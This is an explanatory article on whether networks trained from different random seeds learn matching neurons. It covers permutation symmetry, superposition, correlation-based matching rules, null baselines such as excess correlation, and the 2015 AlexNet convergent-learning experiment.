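# Do Neural Networks Trained from Different Random Seeds Learn the Same Neurons?

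## What it means for two networks to share a neuron

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network many examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights need starting values, which are usually drawn at random. A single number, the random seed, determines these values and often also the order of the examples.

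One complete pass through this procedure is a training run. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds produce networks with different weights that usually perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers this way, and the four accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. Networks with such similar accuracy might have learned the same internal parts, or quite different parts that do the job equally well.

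A new seed is also about the mildest change a researcher can make. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) varied only the seed so that the similarity they found would be a rough upper bound on the similarity between models that also differ in size, data or architecture.

### Neurons, layers and the transformer

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one entry in the resulting list, and its activation is the value of that entry for a given input. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, "neuron" means a whole channel, which consists of all the activations that one filter produces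 across the image. Li and colleagues, like much of the later literature, use "filters", "channels", "neurons" and "units" interchangeably.

Most of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as GPT-2. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It then alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"), which process each token's vector separately. The neurons are in the MLP layers. For an input vector x, an MLP layer computes

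MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, b_in and b_out are learned constants (biases), and σ is the nonlinearity, which acts on each entry separately. Row j of W_in holds the input weights of neuron j. To compute the neuron's activation, the layer takes the dot product of these weights with x, adds the neuron's bias and applies σ. Column j of W_out holds the neuron's output weights, which the layer multiplies by the activation and adds to its output. A neuron's input weights and bias therefore determine which text activates it, and its output weights determine its effect when it is active.

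The vector x comes from the residual stream, which is the running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. At the end of the network, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next in the text.

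### Why neuron 5 has no fixed counterpart

The obvious way to compare two networks would be to look at neuron 5 in the first and neuron 5 in the second. A very small network is enough to show why this fails. Take one input number x and two hidden neurons with the ReLU as nonlinearity:

- neuron 1 computes ReLU(2x − 1), and its output weight is 5;
- neuron 2 computes ReLU(−x + 4), and its output weight is 10.

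For x = 2 the activations are 3 and 2, and the network's output is 5 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 35. Now swap the two neurons, and let each keep its own input weight, bias and output weight. The activations for x = 2 are then 2 and 3, and the output is 10 × 2 + 5 × 3, which is again 35. The same holds for every other x, because the output is a sum and the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. (The output weights do have to move along. If they stay behind, the output becomes 5 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 40, and the result is a different function.)

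This property is permutation symmetry. It also holds in each hidden layer of a deeper network, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the general rule. If P is the matrix that reorders layer l and Q the one that reorders the layer before it, the weights W of layer l become P W Qᵀ and its biases b become P b. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) states that the neurons of a hidden layer "have no inherent ordering". Even the first layer of the image classifiers that Li and colleagues trained, with only 96 channels, has roughly 10¹⁵⁰ possible orderings. Training favours none of them, and the random starting weights determine which neuron ends up in which position.

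There is no reason to expect neuron 5 in one network to correspond to neuron 5 in another, so any comparison has to begin by matching neurons across the two networks. This means running both networks on the same inputs and looking for neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

Reordering neurons is the simplest change that leaves a network's function intact. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists several more, two of which affect what can count as "the same neuron". In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The size of an activation is therefore partly arbitrary, which is one reason researchers compare activations by correlation, which ignores scale. Replacing a neuron with two copies and dividing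 its output weights between them also leaves the output unchanged. One network may therefore have two neurons where another has one, even if both networks compute the same function.

### Three possible outcomes

In 2015, Li and colleagues laid out what the best possible search might find, and the debate has kept to those possibilities since. As an invented example, suppose network A has two neurons, one that responds to dogs and one that responds to cars. The table gives their activations on five pictures, followed by those of three versions of network B that might result from another seed.

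| | Dog on a lawn, day | Car on a road, day | Dog in a car, night | Empty lawn, night | Empty road, day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network A, neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, same neurons reordered: neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, same neurons reordered: neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, same subspace, other axes: neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
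| B, same subspace, other axes: neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, different content: neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, different content: neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first version, B has the same neurons as A in another order. Pairing them up correctly makes the two networks identical.

In the second version, B's neuron 1 is the sum of the dog and car patterns, and its neuron 2 is the dog pattern plus twice the car pattern, so neither is a dog neuron or a car neuron. Both patterns can still be recovered exactly. Twice neuron 1 minus neuron 2 gives the dog pattern, and neuron 2 minus neuron 1 gives the car pattern. The subspace spanned by a group of neurons is the set of all weighted sums of their activation patterns. Here A and B span the same subspace, but their neurons give it different axes.

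In the third version, B's neurons respond to night scenes and to grass, and no weighted sum of them yields a dog neuron or a car neuron, so the two networks represent different features. This can happen even when both networks solve the task. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron networks on XOR (the rule "one or the other but not both") and got six distinct solutions, which fall into two families that compute different functions.

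Comparing single neurons can confirm the first outcome, but it distinguishes poorly between the other two because many neurons lack a close partner in both. Telling a change of axes from a change of content requires comparing groups of neurons. The outcomes can also coexist in one layer, with some neurons matched one to one, others recoverable only as sums of neurons in the other network, and the rest unique to their own network.

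### When single neurons are arbitrary

The second outcome bears on whether a single neuron means anything. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, explain why using a network with no nonlinearity, which multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. Inserting a rotation O after the first step and multiplying W₂ by its inverse leaves the function unchanged, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x equals W₂W₁x, but the neurons in the middle now compute something else. Since any rotation works, a given neuron could represent any feature, and which one it represents is arbitrary.

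A set of axes is privileged if the architecture or training treats them differently from all other directions. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer privileges the neuron axes because it acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation applied before it can't simply be undone afterwards. The residual stream has no such step. In theory, one could rotate it freely by rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, but Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that its coordinates are less arbitrary than that in practice.

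A privileged basis makes it possible for features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a privileged basis a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. It does not guarantee agreement between seeds either, because two networks could each be tied to their own axes and those axes could differ.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that if the axes are arbitrary, studying single units reveals nothing that studying random directions would not. But if the axes are privileged, methods that ignore them throw away real structure.

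### More features than neurons

The example with dogs and cars assumed that each neuron responds to one feature, where a feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. Many real neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Neurons that respond to one coherent feature are called monosemantic, and they seem to be the rarer kind in large language models.

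The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For example, a layer with two neurons could store three features by having dogs activate neuron 1, cars activate neuron 2, and night scenes activate both. A night scene then activates the same neurons as a dog together with a car, so the layer can confuse the two. If the features are rare and hardly ever occur together, this confusion does little harm, and the extra capacity can outweigh it.

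Superposition makes neurons less likely to recur across seeds. Another seed could just as well produce a neuron that responds to cars and dogs, a mixture found in no neuron of the first network. The two networks would then store the same three features without sharing all their neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) build on this reasoning in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They expect a neuron dominated by one feature to recur in an independently trained network, whereas a neuron that mixes many features may do so in a way peculiar to its own network. Gurnee and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis that neurons that recur are more likely to be monosemantic.

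A link between recurrence and meaning remains a hunch to test, since the two are separate properties, as De Varda and colleagues insist. Researchers can measure whether an axis recurs in another network without any notion of what it means, but they need an outside standard to check the claim that it encodes, say, grammatical number. A neuron could recur in every network and remain unintelligible to people, or be intelligible and occur only once. Some definitions blur the two properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives one working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, which makes recurrence part of the definition.

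### Matched neurons and recurring types

The claim that two networks "have the same neurons" can mean two things. In the stricter sense, a neuron in one network has a match in the other that activates on the same inputs. In the looser sense, both networks contain neurons of the same type. For example, two language models might each have neurons that respond to a single word. If those words are "river" and "copper" in the first model and "window" and "Tuesday" in the second, the models share this type of neuron, but none of these neurons match.

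Gurnee and colleagues describe universality as a matter of degree, from components that are formally identical to ones that share only a general motif. They mainly measure it in the stricter sense, by testing whether individual neurons activate on the same inputs across models. But two neurons that activate on the same inputs may still have different output weights, and so affect their models' predictions differently.

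The difference between sharing a specific neuron and sharing only a type of neuron matters for anyone who studies the inside of a model. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain neuron activates on medical text, and the developer then retrains the model from a new seed. The finding carries over only if the new model contains a matched neuron, and the researcher would still have to locate it because it will be in another position. If only the type recurs, the researcher can expect some neurons in the new model to respond to particular subjects, but has to work out which neurons and which subjects.

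Gurnee and colleagues argue that how much networks share should guide how researchers study them. If neurons and the circuits they form are largely the same across models, detailed analysis of one model helps explain all of them, and something like a periodic table of neural circuits is conceivable. If every model is different at this level, automated methods that can be rerun on each new model make more sense than long manual study of single neurons. If only some neurons and circuits recur, Gurnee and colleagues would prioritize those because they are likely to be more fundamental.

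## How neurons are matched and chance matches ruled out

To match neurons by their activations, researchers measure how similarly each pair of neurons, one from each network, responds to the same inputs, then select matches by a rule. To estimate how many matches arise by chance, they run the same procedure where there are no specific matches to find. Each step involves choices, some of which change the final count several-fold.

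### Recording activations on the same inputs

Comparing two neurons' activations only makes sense if both were recorded at the same place in the input. This is easy for models that differ only in their seed, because they split text into the same tokens. Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, through their models and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at each token except padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each text. Li and colleagues recorded each channel of their convolutional networks at every position of every image in a validation set, so two channels count as similar only if they respond to the same parts of the same images.

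Networks of different designs may divide the same input differently, so matching their neurons takes an extra step. One language model may split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and another into "un", "happi" and "ness". Dravid and colleagues divide the text only at boundaries that both models share, here into "un" and "happiness", and average the activations over the tokens in each piece. For image models that cut pictures into different grids, they resample one grid to match the other.

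Storing every neuron's activations would be impractical. GPT-2 medium, the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 24 MLP layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total. At four bytes per number, their activations on 100 million tokens would fill about 39 terabytes. The researchers therefore keep only running totals of each neuron's activations, their squares, and the products of activations for each cross-network pair, and compute the correlations from these totals.

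### Measuring the similarity of two neurons

Suppose a neuron in network A has activations x₁, …, xₙ on n inputs, and a neuron in network B has activations y₁, …, yₙ on the same inputs. Their Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / ( √Σ (xₜ − x̄)² · √Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages and each sum runs over all n inputs. The numerator is large if both neurons are above their averages on the same inputs and below them on the same inputs. The denominator divides by how much each neuron varies, which keeps r between −1 and 1. Doubling all of the second neuron's activations doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so r stays the same. Adding a constant to them changes nothing either, because the average shifts by the same amount. Li and colleagues chose correlation for this independence of scale.

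Correlations between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. In a simple model from Dravid and colleagues, each neuron's activation is the sum of a feature that both networks share and interference from other features, and the interference in one network is unrelated to that in the other. If the shared feature accounts for the same fraction of the variance in both neurons, their correlation equals that fraction. A correlation of 0.5 then means that half of each neuron's variance comes from the shared feature.

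Two neurons can be highly correlated without being the same. In the earlier example with dog and car neurons, one version of network B has a neuron whose activation is the dog pattern plus twice the car pattern. Over the five pictures, it has a correlation of 0.91 with network A's car neuron.

Correlation can also miss a relationship because it only detects straight-line dependence. If one neuron's activation were the square of another's, and the other took positive and negative values equally often, their correlation would be zero even though either activation is closely tied to the other. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about the other, covers such cases:

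I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) )

Here p(a, b) is the probability that the first neuron's activation is a while the second's is b, and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities of each value alone. If the neurons are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. To estimate these probabilities, Li and colleagues sorted 60,000 sampled activations into bins that each held 5% of a neuron's values, with an extra bin for values at or near zero. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer were the same as with correlation. Later studies have mostly used correlation, which takes much less computation for billions of pairs.

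### Choosing the pairs

The steps so far produce a table with one row for each neuron of network A and one column for each neuron of network B. An invented example with three neurons per network shows how the pairing rules differ.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

**Semi-matching** pairs each neuron in A with the B neuron that has the highest correlation in its row. A1 goes with B1 (0.95), A2 also goes with B1 (0.80), and A3 goes with B3 (0.35). Li and colleagues treat correlations below about 0.5 as no match, so A1 and A2 have a match but A3 does not. The pairs depend on which network we start from. If we start from B, each neuron is paired using the highest value in its column, so B2 goes with A2, which were not paired when we started from A.

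**One-to-one matching** uses each neuron once and maximizes the total correlation. Of the six possible pairings, the best is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.05. A1 and A2 again pass the cut-off, but A2's correlation is now 0.75 because B1 is paired with A1.

Picking the highest correlation first and working downwards does not always give the best total. If one neuron has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with two candidates, and another has 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two, starting with the 0.9 leaves only the 0.1 for the other neuron, for a total of 1.0. The opposite pairing gives 1.6. Finding the best total is known as the linear assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. (Li and colleagues name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm instead, which in its standard form maximizes the number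 of pairs and not their total correlation.)

**Mutual nearest neighbours** are pairs whose correlation is the highest in both its row and its column. A1 and B1 qualify. A2 has its highest correlation with B1, but B1 has its highest with A1, so A2 has no match despite a correlation of 0.80. A3 and B3 qualify with a correlation of only 0.35 because the rule has no cut-off. This rule therefore accepts A1 and A3, while the other two accept A1 and A2.

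Dravid and colleagues use this rule to identify Rosetta neurons. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an earlier paper on image models by Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher, uses a looser rule that matches two neurons if each is among the other's five nearest. In the three-neuron example, loosening the rule to the two nearest produces five pairs, including A1 and B2, which have a correlation of 0.30.

### How much correlation luck can produce

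With 98,304 candidates, even a neuron that has no real counterpart will have a best correlation, and that best value might be high by luck. With this much data, however, luck contributes very little. If two neurons are unrelated and the n tokens are independent, their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of N such correlations is then about

√(2 ln N / n) = √(2 ln(98,304) / 100,000,000) ≈ 0.0005

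Neighbouring tokens are not independent, of course, and Gurnee and colleagues fed in text in stretches of 512 tokens. But even if each stretch counted as a single observation, there would still be about 195,000 of them, and the largest chance correlation would be about 0.01. (The formula is less reliable for neurons that are active on only a handful of tokens, because a few coincidences can then dominate the sum.)

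Sampling noise does not explain a best correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 between a neuron and something that should not match it. The more likely cause is shared structure, since both networks process the same text and many neurons in both may depend on the same obvious properties, such as whether a token is punctuation or how far into the text it occurs.

Zero is therefore the wrong baseline. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a paper on brain recordings, recommends that chance correlations average zero, because the null hypothesis there is that the recorded response has no relationship to the stimulus. Two networks trained on the same text are always related in that sense, so it is easy to show that their neurons correlate more than unrelated signals would, and doing so reveals little about individual neurons.

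The same paper notes that shuffling the data and randomizing the training often test different null hypotheses. Null models for neuron matching, which are versions of the experiment without some possible source of matches, also often test different hypotheses.

### Untrained networks and misaligned inputs

Dravid and colleagues ran their matching procedure on untrained networks with random weights, using three seeds for each. They found very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with network size. The matches between trained networks therefore do not come from the architecture alone, or from the larger number of candidates in a larger network.

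In a separate test, they used the same trained networks but shuffled the recorded activations of one of them before computing correlations. Each neuron kept the same set of activation values, but the values no longer lined up with the text or image that produced them. Roughly 20 to 100 matches remained, in models with tens of thousands of neurons or more.

The matching rule could produce many more chance matches than this. If the chance correlations were all independent, about half of the neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour, however small the correlations. With N neurons in each network, any given pair would have a probability of 1/(2N − 1) of being the highest in both its row and its column of the correlation matrix, which gives about N/2 matches over all N² pairs. The actual number is probably so much lower because neurons in the same network correlate with each other, so a few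 neurons can have the highest correlation with many others at once. The test still shows that real matches depend on both networks responding to the same inputs.

Even if the real data pass both tests, many of the matches could arise only because the two layers carry similar information, with no particular correspondence between their neurons. Untrained weights remove everything the networks learned, and shuffling removes everything they have in common on particular inputs, so both tests remove that similar information along with any correspondence between neurons.

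### The rotated baseline

Gurnee and colleagues use a null model that preserves the shared information but not the individual neurons. They multiply the activations V of a whole layer in the other network by a matrix R of random numbers drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so each entry of RV is a random mixture of all the neurons in that layer. The rows of R are almost perpendicular to one another, so the multiplication roughly rotates the layer's axes, although it also stretches some directions and shrinks others. They then find the neuron's best correlation with any of the mixtures, just as they did with the real neurons.

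If the neuron axes were arbitrary, a set of random axes would do about as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtract the best correlation with the mixtures from the best correlation with real neurons. For neuron i and a set M of other networks, the excess correlation is

excess(i) = (1/|M|) Σₘ ( maxⱼ r(i, neuron j of m) − maxⱼ r(i, mixture j of m) )

The sum runs over the networks m in M, and |M| is their number, which was four in their study. A neuron is universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. With invented baselines for the three-neuron example and a single other network, the calculation looks like this:

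| Neuron | Best correlation with a neuron of B | Best correlation with a mixture | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Only A1 passes. A2 has a correlation of 0.80 but fails because a random mixture already reaches half of that. A3 has a mutual nearest neighbour, but its correlation barely exceeds its baseline. A neuron can therefore be a Rosetta neuron without being universal, so percentages based on the two definitions are not directly comparable.

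A high excess correlation rules out the possibility that a neuron has a match only because the two layers hold similar information along arbitrary axes. A low one may mean that the neuron has no counterpart, or that it has a good counterpart whose signal is so widespread in the layer that random mixtures of neurons pick it up too. A low value also does not show that the other network lacks the information, since checking that requires comparing groups of neurons.

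Many neurons are sparse, meaning they are near zero on most tokens and strongly active on a few. A weighted sum of thousands of such neurons tends towards a bell-shaped distribution. This difference in distribution alone limits how well the mixtures can correlate with a sparse neuron, compared with the neurons they replace. A neuron that is fully on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest cannot have a correlation above about 0.27 with any bell-shaped variable, even one that takes its highest values on exactly those tokens. For a neuron that is on half the time, the limit is about 0.80.

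The baseline is therefore likely to be low for sparse neurons, which makes a threshold of 0.5 easier for them to reach. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have strongly lopsided, heavy-tailed activations before the nonlinearity, while those of other neurons are close to bell-shaped. Part of this difference may come from the measure. The size of that part depends on how close the real mixtures are to bell-shaped, and a few neurons with very large activations could keep them from being close. The effect does not make the matches spurious, since two sparse neurons can correlate at 0.8 only if they are active on largely the same tokens. But excess correlation partly measures how much the shape of a neuron's activation distribution differs from that of a mixture. More recent work varies the amount of rotation gradually, or uses other measures of similarity, to see what a match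 depends on.

### Choices that change the count

The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled value exists. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same baseline to five GPT-2 small models, using 5 million tokens. After 300,000 training steps, 11.33% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.4, 5.71% were above 0.5 and 2.41% were above 0.6, so each increase of 0.1 roughly halved the share. A figure such as "5% of neurons are universal" therefore means little without its threshold, although comparing models at the same threshold is still informative.

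The matches depend on both the number and kind of inputs. Dravid and colleagues repeated the matching for two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, using between 1,000 and 100 million tokens. The set of matches became more stable with more tokens, and they chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and computation. For image models they used 50,000 pictures, by which point the number of matches had levelled off.

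Those pictures came from an image generator, because the researchers were matching the generator's own neurons with those of other models and could only record them while it produced images. To check whether using generated pictures distorted the results, they matched two ordinary image models once with real pictures and once with generated ones. The generated pictures led to about 93% as many matches. The overlap between the two sets of matches, which is the number found with both kinds of picture divided by the number found with either, was about 0.8. Because the total changed less than the list of matched neurons, claims about a particular neuron need more caution than claims about the overall share. A test can also miss matches if its inputs lack the content a neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to JavaScript, for example, hardly varies on a collection of novels, so a test on novels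 could easily miss its match.

Researchers also have to decide which layers to search for a match. Li and colleagues compared only neurons in the same layer, while Gurnee and colleagues and Dravid and colleagues searched all layers. A wider search can raise a neuron's best correlation but never lower it. If a match requires two neurons to be each other's nearest neighbour, however, a wider search can also remove matches, because a newly included neuron may be closer to one of the pair. Searching all layers also takes more computation. For a pair of GPT-2 medium models, it requires about 9.7 billion correlations, 24 times as many as comparing each layer only with its counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues found that the most similar neurons tend to be at similar depths, and they suggest searching only nearby layers in larger models.

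Studies that compare more than two networks combine the results in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues average the excess correlation over four other networks before applying the threshold. A neuron with excess values of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 would average 0.55 and count as universal, even though one network has no good match for it. Nandan and colleagues instead compare one reference model with each of the others separately, which gives four sets of universal neurons. *Rosetta Neurons* is the strictest and keeps only neurons that have a match in every model compared. The choice may matter little between seeds of the same model. In GPT-2 medium, the highest and lowest of a neuron's best correlations with the four other networks differed by only 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 for universal neurons.

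Matching rules handle duplicate neurons differently. Li and colleagues imagine a network A that uses six channels to represent faces and a network B that uses five. One-to-one matching leaves A's sixth channel with an almost unrelated partner, so it appears to be unique to A. If B had only one face neuron, mutual nearest neighbours would match it to just one of A's six. Semi-matching can match all six to it, so excess correlation, which relies on semi-matching, can count all six as universal. The number of universal neurons may therefore be larger than the number of different things they respond to.

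In the three-neuron example, A1 and A2 have correlations of 0.95 and 0.80 with B1. Their correlation with each other must therefore be at least 0.57, so they are at least partly redundant. *Rosetta Neurons* handles such cases by also matching a model with itself and grouping neurons that are each other's near neighbours. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons of GPT-2 medium, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. But very few of them had nearly identical weights, so they may respond alike on common inputs and differ on rare ones.

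## The 2015 experiment on four image classifiers

In the early 2010s, researchers often studied a neuron by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) cast doubt on this practice. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most activated a random weighted mixture of neurons had as clear a theme as the images that most activated a single neuron. This suggests that single neurons are not special.

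Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski, Jeff Clune, Hod Lipson and John Hopcroft checked whether separately trained networks learn the same neurons. In a 2016 conference talk, they introduced the problem with the "grandmother neuron", the idea from neuroscience of a cell that responds only to one particular person. A network with such neurons has a local code, in which each neuron represents something by itself, whereas a distributed code represents things only through patterns across many neurons.

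Li and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8), in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The original AlexNet split some layers into halves to run on two graphics processors. The researchers removed the split so that they could study only the groupings of neurons that arise in training. They trained four copies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from different random starting weights. The networks correctly classified 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images, close to the original's 59.3%.

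### Matches layer by layer

Li and colleagues computed the correlation between every channel of the first network, Net1, and every channel in the same layer of the second, Net2. The table gives the share of Net1's channels that had no correlation above 0.5 with any of these Net2 channels, and the approximate number that had at least one.

| Layer | Channels | No partner above 0.5 | Channels with a partner |
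|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 161 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 142 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

About 35% of the 1,376 channels across the five layers had a partner. Li and colleagues say conv1 and conv5 have the highest average correlations, but this is hard to reconcile with the table, where a far larger share of channels had a partner in conv2 than in conv5. In the same passage, they describe conv1 and conv2 as more convergent than the other three layers, which fits the shares.

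The best pairs had correlations close to 1, and the worst pairs in conv1 had correlations of about 0.3. For the eight best and eight worst pairs in each layer, the researchers compared the image patches that activated each channel most. The two channels in each of the best pairs responded to nearly the same patterns, while in the worst pairs, Net1's channel responded to something that no single channel in Net2 responded to. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably, while others are rare and appear in only some networks.

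The researchers got similar results when they repeated the matching with mutual information, but the published comparison covers only conv1 and conv2, where most channels already had a match. The check would have been more informative for conv4, where almost no channels had one.

### Six face filters against five

Li and colleagues paired the channels by both semi-matching and one-to-one matching. The two methods gave most channels the same partner, especially channels with high correlations. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation.

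The researchers explained this by suggesting that the two networks may use different numbers of channels for the same content. They gave the hypothetical example of six face filters in one network and five in the other. Their later clustering found a real case, in which four channels in Net1 and three in Net2 responded to green objects.

Neither rule can detect a channel that combines several channels of the other network. Suppose a channel in Net1 is the sum of k channels in Net2 that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Its correlation with each of them is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two channels and 0.45 for five. With five, the channel would count as having no partner, even though adding the five Net2 channels reproduces it exactly.

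### Predicting a neuron from several others

To find such combinations, Li and colleagues trained a "mapping layer" that predicts each channel of Net2 from a weighted sum of Net1's channels. If xᵢ is the activation of channel i in Net1 and yⱼ that of channel j in Net2, training looks for weights wᵢⱼ that minimize

Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)² + λ Σᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

averaged over images and positions. The first term is the prediction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges each weight in proportion to its size. A weight stays above zero only if it reduces the error by more than it costs, so a larger λ leaves fewer channels in each sum. One-to-one matching is the extreme case where each sum has a single term and no two sums use the same channel. Before training, the researchers rescaled all channels to vary equally, since otherwise the channels with the largest activations would have dominated the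 error.

They tried six penalties. The table shows the prediction error for four of them.

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 0.001 barely raised the error, even though it set most weights to zero. For conv1, the researchers chose a slightly larger penalty (about 0.0025). Each Net2 channel then depended on an average of 4.7 Net1 channels, and the error was 0.235. For conv2, they kept 0.001, and each Net2 channel depended on an average of 2.5 Net1 channels. They concluded that one or a few neurons in one network are enough to predict a neuron in the other.

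The largest penalty probably pushes nearly all weights to zero, so its error of about 0.5 in every layer is roughly the error with no useful prediction. The conv1 mapping with 4.7 channels reduces this baseline error by a little over half. The conv2 mapping with 2.5 channels reduces it by only about a quarter, and the conv2 mapping with no penalty by less than 30%. A few conv2 channels therefore predict nearly as well as all 256, but neither prediction is good.

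For conv3 to conv5, the mapping did poorly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why, and drew no strong conclusions about these layers. In the table, a small penalty gave a lower error than no penalty in all five layers. Without a penalty, the mapping can use any weights, including those found with a penalty, so its lowest possible error on the same data cannot be higher. Most likely, training without a penalty stopped before it reached the best weights.

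Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, also attributed the problem to the training. They avoided it by computing the exact least-squares solution with a formula and then training further from there. They used a single linear layer to connect the first part of one network to the last part of another that started from different random weights. The combined networks often came close to the original accuracy, even when the connection was in a later layer. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports a similar result for all layers. Both papers show that later layers carry usable information in a compatible form. However, they measure only whether the combined network still classifies well, which does not require predicting every channel accurately.

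### Small groups of matching neurons

Li and colleagues then looked for groups of channels in Net1 that correspond to groups in Net2. Their first method started with the 192 conv1 channels, 96 from each network, and merged the two with the largest mapping weight between them into a group. It then kept merging the two channels or groups with the largest average weight between their members until a single group remained, after 191 merges. The merges form a tree, with closely related channels on neighbouring branches.

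Most of the smallest groups in this tree consisted of one channel from each network. This is largely because the method gives zero weight to links between different channels of the same network, so the first merges almost have to join channels from different networks. The slightly larger groups are more informative. Some contained four channels from each network, with several channels in one network helping to predict those in the other.

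The second method, spectral clustering, used correlations within and between the networks. It links two channels if their correlation is above a threshold, then divides the channels into groups with strong links within groups and weak links between them. To find the groups, it forms the matrix L = D − W, where W holds the strengths of the links and D is a diagonal matrix holding the total strength of each channel's links. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give the channels coordinates that place strongly linked channels close together, and a standard clustering algorithm then groups the channels by these coordinates.

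In conv1, this produced groups that responded to diagonal edges at 45 or 135 degrees, and others that responded to blobs of colour. In conv2, one group had three channels from each network that responded to red and magenta objects. Some groups contained channels from only one network.

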